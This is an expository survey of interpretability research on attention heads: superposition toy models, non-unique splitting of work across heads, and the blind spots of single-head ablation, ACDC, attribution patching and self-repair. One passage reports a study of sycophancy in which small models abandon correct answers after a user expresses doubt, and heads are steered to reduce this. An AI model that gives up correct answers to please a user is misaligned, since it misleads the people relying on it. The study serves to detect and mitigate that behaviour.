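The argument that one head can't keep the rules apart depends on the useful information coming from the source token. In this algorithm the heads read the current token, so their OV circuits receive the information that distinguishes the rules. The source token affects the result only by drawing the second head's attention away. This works because softmax weights sum to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to others.

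The same two heads can handle a third rule, or a tenth, by storing one more pair of tokens in each OV circuit for each added rule. Having more rules than heads therefore didn't show that the heads were scarce. But in the models Anthropic trained, each head handled a subset of the rules, instead of one head predicting and the other cancelling.

### Two heads with opposite preferences

The July algorithm depends on the current token differing from rule to rule. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, by Greenspan and Wynroe, uses a task in which that token is always the same. Each sequence contains two "signal" tokens from 1 to 4, along with some irrelevant tokens, and ends in 0. At the 0, the model must output the pair of signal tokens, ignoring their order. There are ten possible pairs, including repeats such as (3,3). The right output depends on both signal tokens, so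 a head that reads only one of them can't determine the answer in general.

The main model has one layer with two heads and solves the task perfectly. Each head has a ranking of the signal tokens and gives nearly all its attention to the highest-ranked one present. The first head's ranking is 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second head's is the reverse (1, 4, 3, 2). If the two signal tokens differ, each head therefore attends to a different one, and together they cover both.

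A preference order also lets a head's output reflect tokens that it isn't reading. If the first head attends to 4, there can't be a 2 or a 3 in the sequence, since it would have attended to one of those instead. In an idealised version of the scheme, the first head promotes these pairs:

| Token the first head reads | Tokens ruled out | Pairs it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (1,2) |
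| 3 | 2 | (3,3), (3,4), (1,3) |
| 4 | 2, 3 | (4,4), (1,4) |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | (1,1) |

In the sequence "3 … 4 0", the first head reads 3 and promotes (3,3), (3,4) and (1,3). The second head reads 4, which rules out 1, and promotes (4,4), (3,4) and (2,4). Both heads promote (3,4) and no other pair, so it scores highest.

The elimination step matters mainly for repeated tokens. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, one head can promote every pair with a 3 and the other every pair with a 4, and (3,4) is still the only overlap. If it contains 3 twice, both heads read 3, and without elimination they would promote the same four pairs. The opposite orders prevent this because the first head has ruled out 2 and the second has ruled out 1 and 4, so (3,3) is the only pair both promote. The trained heads followed this scheme only roughly. One of them, for example, slightly raised some pairs that didn't contain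 the token it was reading.

The model solved the task with perfect accuracy even when its heads were so narrow that each head's short vector had only one number. When the vectors had fewer than three numbers, the heads sometimes divided their attention between tokens in a way that was much harder to interpret.

A single head can also solve the task if its vector has at least four numbers, enough to distinguish the four signal tokens. It can attend equally to both signal tokens, and for each one its OV circuit adds 3 to the score of the repeated pair and 2 to the score of every other pair that contains the token. If the tokens are 3 and 4, averaging gives (3,4) a score of 2, (3,3) and (4,4) scores of 1.5, and pairs such as (1,3) a score of 1. If 3 appears twice, (3,3) gets 3 and every other pair containing a 3 gets 2. According to a later reply on the post, one of its two authors worked out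 this solution on paper before training any models. With two heads, each wide enough to do the whole task, the model still tended to divide it between them.

### A natural division of work

In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan objected to calling either result superposition. The July algorithm splits Anthropic's task into two sensible parts, with one head copying and another cancelling. Chan argued that this is a division of work the researchers hadn't thought of, not a case of too many things squeezed into too few heads. He applied the same reasoning to the two-head model with opposite preferences. Its heads were narrow, so each held about half of one computation, whereas in superposition one head would hold several.

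Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, explains why the strict meaning of superposition matters. When features outnumber dimensions, no linear transformation can separate them all. If there are fewer features than dimensions, a suitable change of coordinates can separate them, however mixed they look in individual neurons or heads. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers using

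$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

The problem has only two dimensions, and the network uses $x+y$ and $x-y$ as its units. Its neurons therefore respond to both $x$ and $y$, and someone who expects a separate neuron for each may wrongly conclude that the network is short of space.

The disagreement is largely about how to count rules. Five skip-trigrams with the same source can be counted as five rules or as the single rule "if 0 is present, apply this table of replacements to the current token". The rules outnumber the two heads only if they are counted separately. Chan also notes that softmax lets one-layer transformers do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can, so there is no strong reason to treat skip-trigrams as the model's own units.

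The reply to Chan's comment largely accepted the objection, leaving only the claim that a rule can be spread over several heads. Anthropic's May 2023 models show that training can produce this spread, so that one head's weights give a misleading picture of the rule. They do not show that the layer had run out of heads. Greenspan and Wynroe's model shows that two heads can each narrow down the answer so that their sum determines it, even when one head could have done the whole job. The reply still defended opposite preference orders as a pattern that might occur in language models, which often need several pieces of context at once.

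Researchers have run into the same difficulty with neurons. One toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than representing just 50 of the functions should allow. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs in the training labels. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

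### Five attentional features in two heads

The toy model that Anthropic described in January 2024 avoids the dispute over what to count because the researchers defined its five attentional features in advance. Each feature had its own random OV matrix. For every training example, the researchers generated random residual-stream vectors and a random attention pattern for each feature. The OV matrices and attention patterns were both sparse, with most entries zero. The target was the combined output of all five features, passed through a ReLU.

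The model had only two heads. It received the five attention patterns and learned a mixing matrix that combined them into two. It used the same matrix to combine the five OV matrices into two. Let $m_k$ be the pair of numbers that determines how much of feature $k$ goes into each head. Multiplying everything out gives the model's output at position $i$:

$$\hat{y}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} \langle m_k, m_l\rangle \sum_{j} A^k_{ij}\, W^l_{OV}\, x_j\Big)$$

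When $k = l$, a feature's attention pattern is correctly paired with its own OV matrix. The other terms are interference, in which the model attends according to one feature and writes according to another. Removing all the interference would require the five $m_k$ to be at right angles to one another, which is impossible in two dimensions. The coefficients have the same form as those in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, with attentional features in place of words.

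If the five directions had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle, correct pairings would have a coefficient of 1, pairings between neighbours 0.31, and the rest −0.81. Anthropic plotted the learned values and found a geometric arrangement much like those in its earlier toy models of superposition.

Sparse OV matrices were important, as the researchers tended to see no signs of superposition with dense ones. This is likely because a wrong pairing disturbs only a few outputs when the matrix is sparse, but nearly all of them when it is dense.

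Chan's objection has much less force here. The five features are random and independent, so there is no obvious two-part algorithm for the researchers to have missed. The model shows that training can produce attention superposition under suitable conditions. But it is less like a real transformer than the skip-trigram models are, because it is given its attention patterns and doesn't compute them from tokens. Its description also mentions no constraint, such as softmax, that would keep the mixed attention weights positive and make them sum to one. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues recall that a toy model of attention features in superposition helped make the subject a priority for Anthropic's team. That gave the team a reason to look for attention superposition in real models, but it isn't evidence that it occurs there.

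Training can produce a similar compromise in ordinary softmax heads. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a three-head model trained on two regression tasks at once. With at least four heads, each task gets its own pair, one head with positive weights and one with negative weights. In the three-head model, one head is positive, one is negative, and the third is negative for the first task and positive for the second.

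### Separating the rules again

Mathwin and colleagues tried to undo the sharing of heads. They first trained a one-layer model with four heads on five OV-incoherent rules, from 0 … 1 → 6 to 0 … 5 → 10. They counted a rule as belonging to one head if the model still ranked the right token highest no matter which other heads they switched off. Four of the rules each belonged to a single head, and the other was spread over all four heads.

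They then trained a replacement layer with eight heads, called a gated attention block, to reproduce the original layer's output. In each new head, a gate multiplies the attention from position $i$ to position $j$:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = g_{ij}\, A_{ij}, \qquad g_{ij} = \text{clamp}(q_i k_j,\, 0,\, 1)$$

The head computes the numbers $q_i$ and $k_j$ from the residual stream at the two positions. The clamp function turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1, so a gate can close a connection completely, which softmax can't do.

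The training loss penalises both errors in the output and heads that open their gates to the same pair of positions. For gate values $g_1, \ldots, g_8$, the second penalty is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{8} g_h^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

One fully open gate gives a penalty of 1, while two half-open gates give about 1.59, so concentrating a connection in one head lowers the penalty. Training could also have lowered it by shrinking the gates and enlarging the layer's outputs to compensate, so the researchers normalised the weights that determine what each head writes.

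After training, each of the five rules relied on a single head. For example, one head was enough to apply the rule 0 … 4 → 9, whichever of the other seven heads the researchers switched off. The method also worked on a two-head model with three rules and a three-head model with four rules. In both cases, the new layer had twice as many heads as the original.

These results show that a layer with enough heads can reproduce the behaviour with one head per rule. They don't show that the original layer contained five separate units, because the new layer started from random weights and learned only to match the outputs. The original layer's four heads may have been enough, since the July 2023 algorithm needs only two. Mathwin and colleagues also did not compare the block extensively with an ordinary eight-head layer, so the extra heads may explain part of the improvement.

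The penalty applies only when heads in the same layer connect the same two positions. It may therefore miss cases like Greenspan and Wynroe's, where the heads usually read different tokens. A comment on *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a harder case, in which three kinds of information are each too large for one head to copy but fit in two. Three heads can handle them in overlapping pairs: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 1. With six heads, each kind could have its own pair, which would make every head easier to interpret. But two heads would still attend to the same token each time, so the penalty would not push the model toward that arrangement.

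### Thousands of rules and eight heads

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, came across a possible case of superposition while studying how a small model's strategy changes during training. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each. It receives two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and must then label a third. By the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the third character to the label the model has learned for it, and copy that label to the output, even if the label follows the wrong character in the input. This amounts to a skip-trigram, "label … character → label", for each of 12,800 classes of character.

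On average, all eight second-layer heads behave alike, and attention to the right label levels off at about 0.8. Their attention can differ considerably on individual sequences, though. The researchers sharpened one head's attention by lowering its softmax temperature, which shifts weight towards the highest-scoring token. This improved performance when the other second-layer heads were off, but often made it worse when all of them were active.

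One possible explanation is that the heads make different errors, which partly cancel as long as no head is too sharp. Sharpening a head would then strengthen its errors along with its correct choices. Singh and colleagues suspect superposition because the model has so many rules and so few heads, but they describe their evidence as preliminary. Chan's point about counting applies here too, since all 12,800 rules can be described as finding a character's label and copying it. The limit may be the eight numbers each head has for comparing characters with labels, rather than the number of heads.

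## Why training leaves the division of work among heads open

The small skip-trigram models could often divide the same rules among their heads in more than one way. The training loss depends on the heads only through their sum, so it is the same for any two divisions that give the same sum on the training data. Something other than the loss must therefore determine which division the model learns.

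### Three heads and one sum

*Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to show this exactly. The model has one attention layer with three heads and learns two tasks at once. Each input is three numbers, $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In task A, $x_0$ and $x_1$ are each randomly 1 or −1, $x_2$ is 0, and the right answer is $b x_1$. In task B, $x_0$ and $x_2$ are random, $x_1$ is 0, and the right answer is $a x_0 + c x_2$. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive. The tasks conflict over $x_0$, which the model should ignore in task A and multiply by $a$ in task B.

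For each input number $x_j$, a head divides its attention between two fixed tokens with opposite values. Their scores are $x_j qk$ and $-x_j qk$, where $q$ and $k$ are the head's query and key weights for that number. After the softmax, the difference between the two attention weights is

$$\frac{e^{x_j qk} - e^{-x_j qk}}{e^{x_j qk} + e^{-x_j qk}} = \tanh(x_j qk)$$

The head multiplies this by a value weight $v$ and an output weight $o$. Since $x_j$ is always −1, 0 or 1, and $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, head $h$ contributes exactly $x_j c_{hj}$, where

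$$c_{hj} = o_{hj}\, v_{hj} \tanh(q_{hj} k_{hj})$$

The model's prediction is the sum of these contributions, $w_0 x_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $w_j = c_{1j} + c_{2j} + c_{3j}$. Its average squared error is $w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2$ on task A and $(w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$ on task B. If the model trains equally on both tasks, the best values are $w_1 = b$, $w_2 = c$ and the compromise $w_0 = a/2$, which leaves an error of $a^2/4$ on each task.

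The individual coefficients affect the loss only through the three sums. There are nine coefficients, so six degrees of freedom remain. Suppose the best value of one $w_j$ is 1. The heads could produce it in any of these ways:

| Coefficients of heads 1, 2 and 3 | $w_j$ | $w_j$ without head 1 | Heads with a coefficient larger than 0.4 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | Head 1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | None |
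| 2, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | −1 | All three |

The three intact models behave identically, but an analyst who keeps only heads above the 0.4 cut-off would conclude that one head does all the work in one model, no head does any in another, and one head counteracts two others in the third.

### How free the split is in a real attention layer

A full attention layer has less freedom than this, but parts of the OV circuits can still move between heads with the same attention pattern. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this freedom to split one head exactly into two with the same QK circuit.

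Such cases are exceptional. According to *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024), each head in a layer with typical weights has a unique role. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) likewise concludes that, for almost all weights, two attention layers of the same shape that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their heads and in the coordinates each head uses internally.

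These theorems are about layers that agree on every possible input, but training tests a model only on the inputs in its data. In the three-head model, suppose one version has a single active head with $qk = 2$ and a coefficient of 1, and another has three heads with $qk = 0.5$ and coefficients of 1/3. They agree when $x_j$ is −1, 0 or 1, the only values in the training data. At $x_j = 2$, the first would output 1.04 and the second 1.65, because tanh has levelled off in the first but not in the second. Training therefore can't distinguish the two versions, even though they compute different functions. Language models also never reach a perfect loss, so different divisions of work need only perform about equally well for training to leave the choice between them open.

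### What settles the split

In the three-head model, random initial weights and gradient descent are enough to determine how the heads divide the input numbers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the initial weights are small enough, each input number almost always ends up with a single head. Each of the three heads is equally likely to get it, regardless of which heads get the other numbers. Two training runs can therefore reach the same predictions with different heads handling the same input number.

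This happens because a head's weights grow faster as they get larger. While the weights are small, $c$ is roughly the product $o v q k$, so each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. These rates are also proportional to the remaining error, so growth stops when the error reaches zero. For example, suppose one head starts with all four weights at 0.11 and another with all four at 0.10. If tanh is replaced by its linear approximation near zero, the second head's coefficient is only about 0.003 when the first head's reaches 1. If both heads start with weights ten times smaller, the second head's coefficient is only about 0.0000003 at that point.

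The split matters when someone removes a head. With probability 4/9, the head that handles $x_0$ handles neither of the other two numbers. In that case, removing it eliminates the error on task A but quadruples the error on task B. With $a = 2$ and $b = c = 1$, the errors go from 1 on each task to 0 on task A and 4 on task B. If all three heads shared every coefficient equally, the intact model would make the same predictions, but with the same values, removing any one head would change the errors to about 0.56 on task A and 1.89 on task B.

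Nguyen and colleagues built the model after finding that removing a few heads can improve real language models. Removing at most three heads from SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on an arithmetic test from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent. They present their theory as a possible mechanism and don't claim it explains this result.

In other models of training, heads overlap more at the start. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), all the heads first learn the most important attention pattern, and some later move on to others. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, also derive an early phase without specialisation, after which heads learn different signals one after another. So the division of work an analyst finds may depend partly on when training stopped.

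Weight decay could also break the tie, but which split it favours depends on what it penalises. A penalty on the squared coefficients themselves would favour spreading the work evenly, since three coefficients of 1/3 have squares that add up to only 1/3. But weight decay acts on weights, and a head's coefficient is a product of weights. If $c = uv$, then

$$\frac{u^2 + v^2}{2} \ge |uv| = |c|$$

with equality when $u$ and $v$ have the same size. Once the two factors are balanced, the penalty is therefore $|c|$. It is the same for every split of $w = 1$ into coefficients that are all positive or zero, and higher only if some coefficients are negative and have to be cancelled by others.

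*Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) proves the general rule that if a coefficient $c$ is the product of $D$ factors, the lowest possible average of their squares is $|c|^{2/D}$. With four factors this is $\sqrt{|c|}$, which favours putting everything in one head.

| What the squared penalty applies to | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2, −0.5, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coefficient itself | 1 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
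| Two factors | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Four factors | 1 | 1.73 | 2.83 |

Each coefficient in the three-head model depends on four weights, but because of the tanh, it isn't exactly their product. Accounting for the tanh changes the last row to 1.15, 1.82 and 3.32, so a single head still has the lowest value. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't include weight decay, but adding it would probably also favor a single head.

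In ordinary heads the factors are matrices. Jermyn and colleagues note that penalising the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ has the same minima as penalising the nuclear norm of their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of the product's singular values, and it plays the role of $|c|$. If the same holds for the OV circuit, dividing it between two heads in positive shares doesn't increase the penalty. But both heads need a full copy of the QK circuit to attend to the same places, so the penalty for that circuit doubles. Weight decay should therefore discourage exact duplicates when one head is wide enough to do the work. This argument doesn't show how heads with different attention patterns should divide a task.

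### Retraining the same language model

If chance helps to decide which head does what, retraining a model from new random weights should change its heads more than its overall behaviour. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested this on small language models in 26 configurations. They trained each 2-, 4- and 8-layer configuration 50 times and each 12-layer one five times. They matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run, and used that similarity to measure the head's stability.

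Heads in the middle layers were the least repeatable. In one 8-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that wrote to it, which would be expected if training constrains the sum of the heads' outputs more tightly than each head's output.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the residual stream that ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Heads in the early and late layers also tended to resemble others in their own layer, which makes a good match easier to find. And two runs may have learned somewhat different computations, in which case their heads would differ for reasons other than how each run happened to divide the work.

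Switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, a version with weight decay, made heads noticeably more repeatable in the deeper models but barely changed the models' prediction accuracy. So a training choice that barely affects performance can affect which heads an analyst finds. Bali and colleagues attribute the greater repeatability to smaller weights and activations. They didn't test whether AdamW also concentrates each function in fewer heads. The penalties in the table above are only a rough guide to its effect, because AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss.

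### When one head isn't enough

Sometimes the task requires heads to cooperate. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays put. It also emits a token that partly reveals its state. To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the current state from these tokens.

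A hint from $n$ steps back should affect the estimate in proportion to $(1 - 3x)^n$, where $1 - 3x$ is an eigenvalue of the process's transition matrix. If $x$ is below 1/3, the eigenvalue is positive and older hints count for less, so one head with steadily decaying attention can combine them. If $x$ is above 1/3, the process tends to leave its current state, so a hint that it was in state 1 one step ago is evidence that it is in a different state now. With $x = 0.5$, hints from one, two and three steps back affect the estimate in proportion to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125.

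A single head can't produce this alternation, because attention weights are never negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head models performed worse on such processes, but adding a second head solved the problem. The two heads write in opposite directions, and their combined output follows the predicted pattern. The theory fixes only the difference between their contributions, so an influence of −0.5 could come from 0 minus 0.5 or from 0.2 minus 0.7, provided that each head's attention weights sum to one.

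### Independent computations in shared heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* extends the question to several hidden processes running at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated training data of this kind from five independent processes, or factors. At each step, three of the factors emitted one of three symbols and the other two emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, giving 432 possible tokens plus one for the start of a sequence. The transformer received only token numbers, with no indication that each one combined five symbols.

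The model nevertheless learned to track the factors separately. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its residual stream. Shai and colleagues had predicted about 10 if the model stored each factor in its own subspace, and 135 if it tracked every combination of hidden states. The subspaces for different factors were nearly at right angles to one another.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that one head can contribute to several factors, even when the factors' representations are this cleanly separated. Other heads specialise in one factor or work together on one. How the heads divide the work depends on the spectrum of the processes, the number of heads available and the course of training.

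A constructed example shows how two independent computations can share heads. Suppose factor F has an eigenvalue of 0.5 and factor G has one of −0.5. If each factor had its own heads, F would need one and G would need two. Two shared heads can handle both factors if head 1 attends to tokens an even number of steps back and head 2 to tokens an odd number of steps back. Both heads write positively into F's subspace, but in G's subspace head 1 writes positively and head 2 negatively.

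| Steps back | Attention of head 1 | Attention of head 2 | Effect on F (sum) | Effect on G (head 1 minus head 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The rest of each head's attention goes to the current token, and the embedding can compensate for what this adds. Neither attention pattern matches the steady decay needed for F or the alternation needed for G, but both the decay and the alternation appear when the heads' contributions are combined separately for each factor.

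The study's measure, effective subspace attention, is based on this idea. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into a factor's subspace. For a factor with a single direction, as in the example, the simplest quantity of this kind is

$$E^f_{ij} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, s^f_h$$

where $s^f_h$ is how strongly head $h$ writes along factor $f$'s direction, with a plus or minus sign. If a head paid half as much attention to every earlier token but wrote twice as strongly, its attention map would change while these products stayed the same. In the trained transformers, the study recovered the predicted computation from the combined contributions even when the individual attention maps were unreadable.

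This requires knowing which subspaces to examine. Shai and colleagues could identify them by varying one hidden process while keeping the symbols from the other four fixed, and could check the result against a known answer, which isn't available for natural language. Nguyen and colleagues gave their model its three features in advance, so training determined only which heads used them. In a language model, an unreadable head may be doing several jobs or one part of a shared job, or the analyst may have divided the computation wrongly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead looks for units in the weights without assuming that they match heads, and finds that in a small language model these units typically span several heads.

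## What tests of one head at a time miss

Training may not determine how attention heads divide a task, but most accounts of their roles begin by scoring each head separately. The scores yield a head map, which lists the heads that matter for some behaviour and usually gives each one a role. The map can omit a signal spread across many heads even if every score is accurate.

### How researchers map heads

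The simplest method is to look at attention patterns, or to score each head by how much it attends to a particular position. This covers only the QK circuit. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect of a head's output on the logits. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a head's output. Its accuracy indicates how much information about that property the output contains, whether or not the model uses it. Ablation and patching measure a head's effect on the model's output, including effects that pass through later components.

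Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied one kind of sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user expresses doubt. They trained a separate probe on each head of two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, to tell these cases from ones where the model kept its answer. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, yielded highly accurate probes, and these heads attended particularly to the user's words of doubt. When the researchers shifted the outputs of the highest-ranked heads away from sycophancy, Gemma abandoned 34.4 per cent of its correct answers, down from 40.7 per cent, and Llama abandoned 25.0 per cent, down from 51.7 per cent.

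These heads can influence the behaviour, but other heads may also carry relevant information. A probe on Gemma's residual stream, which includes the outputs of all heads up to that point, reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. Many weakly informative heads could contribute to that figure without any of them ranking highly. Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to influence. Probes on Gemma's MLP layers reached 97.3 per cent, but steering with them left the model slightly less accurate after the user's challenge than no steering.

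Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, used a head map to reduce the compute a model needs for long texts. They measured how much each head added to the logit of the correct answer on a retrieval task. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many contributed almost nothing. They kept ordinary attention for the heads that mattered for retrieval and gave the rest linear attention, whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. With seven linear heads for every ordinary one, the model matched the long-context performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for every ordinary one. The map was clearly useful for choosing heads, but the team trained the hybrid further after the swap, so the replaced heads may have mattered in the original model.

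### One head out, one head in

Single-head tests can miss a signal spread across heads, like the one from the ten heads that each write 0.1 along one direction. One test removes a head from the full set, which lowers the total $s$ from 1.0 to 0.9. The other adds a head to an empty set, which raises $s$ from 0 to 0.1.

| Reader | Output with all ten | Loss from removing one | Sum of the ten losses | Gain from adding one to none |
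|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $s$ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Threshold, $\text{ReLU}(s - 0.75)$ | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Saturating, $\min(s, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With the threshold reader, removing one head at a time makes each head seem responsible for 40 per cent of the output, so the ten losses add up to four times the true total. Adding a single head doesn't change the output. With the saturating reader, removing a head doesn't change the output, and the gains from adding each of the ten heads singly add up to twice the true total.

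With the linear reader, both tests correctly attribute 10 per cent of the output to each head, but a 15 per cent cut-off would discard all ten.

Chen and colleagues built a small transformer with two heads that each write 1, and gave it readers of the same two shapes, $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ for an AND gate and $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ for an OR gate. They used the gates to show why faithfulness and completeness, two common standards for a good circuit, conflict. A circuit is faithful if it alone reproduces the model's output. It is complete, in their version, if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. A faithful circuit needs only one input to each OR gate, so a search that favours small circuits will drop the others. But a complete circuit needs all of them, because any input left in the model keeps the gate working.

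### Pruning with a cut-off

Automated circuit search was meant to replace much of the manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a pruning algorithm that starts with the full graph of components and connections and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the value each edge carries with its value from an altered prompt. If the replacement increases the difference from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

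In one test case, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Each comparison uses the graph as pruned so far, so many small losses can accumulate. Suppose ACDC prunes the ten heads by replacing each output with zero, and measures the effect of each deletion by the change in the reader's output.

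| Reader | Heads kept with a cut-off of 0.08 | Heads kept with a cut-off of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | All ten | None |
| Threshold | All ten | None |
| Saturating | The last five examined | None |

Each deletion lowers the output by at most 0.1, so with a cut-off of 0.12 the search deletes all ten heads, which removes the whole output. With a cut-off of 0.08, the search can delete five heads without lowering the output, because the reader saturates, but deleting a sixth would lower it.

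In practice, ACDC usually measures the effect of a deletion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change. With the linear reader, deleting the first head would add 1 unit to the divergence, the second 3, the third 5, and the tenth 19. A cut-off of 10 units therefore removes the first five heads examined and keeps the other five, although all ten are identical. Conmy and colleagues examined the higher-numbered heads in a layer first, so in a tie like this the lower-numbered ones would be kept. They reported one real case where the order changed the result.

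Even if the search restarts until no single head can be deleted, the remaining circuit can contain a group of heads that could be deleted together. If one head writes 0.3 and another writes −0.3 along the same direction, deleting either changes the total but deleting both doesn't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that there are infinitely many cases in which this exhaustive search leaves a removable group.

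There may also be several equally good circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly the same contribution to the output, each can serve as a faithful circuit. The theorem assumes that the effects are approximately linear and that such a pair exists, so it doesn't show how often such pairs occur. With the saturating reader, heads 1 to 5 and heads 6 to 10 are an extreme example, because the two groups share no heads and each reproduces the full output.

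The choice of replacement activations matters as much as the order. If the ten heads are active on half the prompts, each head's average output is 0.05. Replacing an active head's output with this average lowers the linear reader's output by only 0.05, so a search with a cut-off of 0.08 deletes all ten heads instead of keeping them. Conmy and colleagues found that their results were very sensitive to this choice. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with activations from altered inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

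The measure of success also determines which heads a search can find. GPT-2 small contains "negative" heads that push against the right answer. Searches designed to preserve the logit difference between the right and wrong answers missed these heads, and searches using the Kullback–Leibler divergence found them only at very small cut-offs. Head maps made by hand aren't a fully reliable check on these results, since Conmy and colleagues thought the maps probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones.

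### Estimating the effects from gradients

Testing tens of thousands of edges one by one is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from a single backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses to find gradients. If $x_i$ is the original activation, $\tilde{x}_i$ its replacement and $L$ the measure of the output, the estimated effect is

$$(\tilde{x}_i - x_i)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

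This estimate treats the rest of the model as linear near its current state. In the ten-head example, the slope at $s = 1$ is 1 for the linear and threshold readers and 0 for the saturating one, so the estimated loss is 0.1 for the first two and 0 for the third. Removing one head gives the same losses, so the estimate misses the same effects.

EAP misses more than ACDC does when heads are interchangeable, because it scores each edge with all the others still in place. Chen and colleagues built a two-head OR gate in which ACDC kept one head, determined by the search order, and EAP found neither.

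A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the original and the altered one. If these inputs move all ten heads together from full strength to zero, the average slope is 0.5 for the saturating reader and 0.25 for the threshold reader. Each head then scores 0.05 for the first reader and 0.025 for the second, and the ten scores add up to the true total for each reader. But each score is still only 10 per cent of the total, so the 15 per cent cut-off would again discard all ten heads.

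Chen and colleagues instead combined estimates from both patching directions. Removing the resulting circuits damaged GPT-2 small more than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, as expected if they contain more of the interchangeable parts. The circuits also varied less between runs with different random seeds. For 1,000-edge circuits on indirect object identification, two runs disagreed on average on about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and about 90 fewer with EdgePruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. The combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's output on their own, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would see little reason to prefer them.

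### When later components compensate

Removing a head can also change what later components do, often in a way that partly makes up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair and first noticed it in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, where three heads called name movers copy the right name ("Mary" in the example about the store) to the output.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much other heads compensate for the loss of the name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the right name's logit was on average 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three name movers reduced this lead only to 2.29, while eight "backup" heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead shrank by a further 0.57.

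The backups are hard to find in the intact model. Gong and colleagues tested how well standard scores ranked the eight backups above the other 133 candidate heads, using a measure where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Removing one head at a time scored 0.60, EAP-IG 0.58, and two other gradient methods 0.65 and 0.67. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers scored 0.94. Gong and colleagues also prove that if a backup is completely inactive until another component fails, scores based only on its activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can't distinguish it from an irrelevant head.

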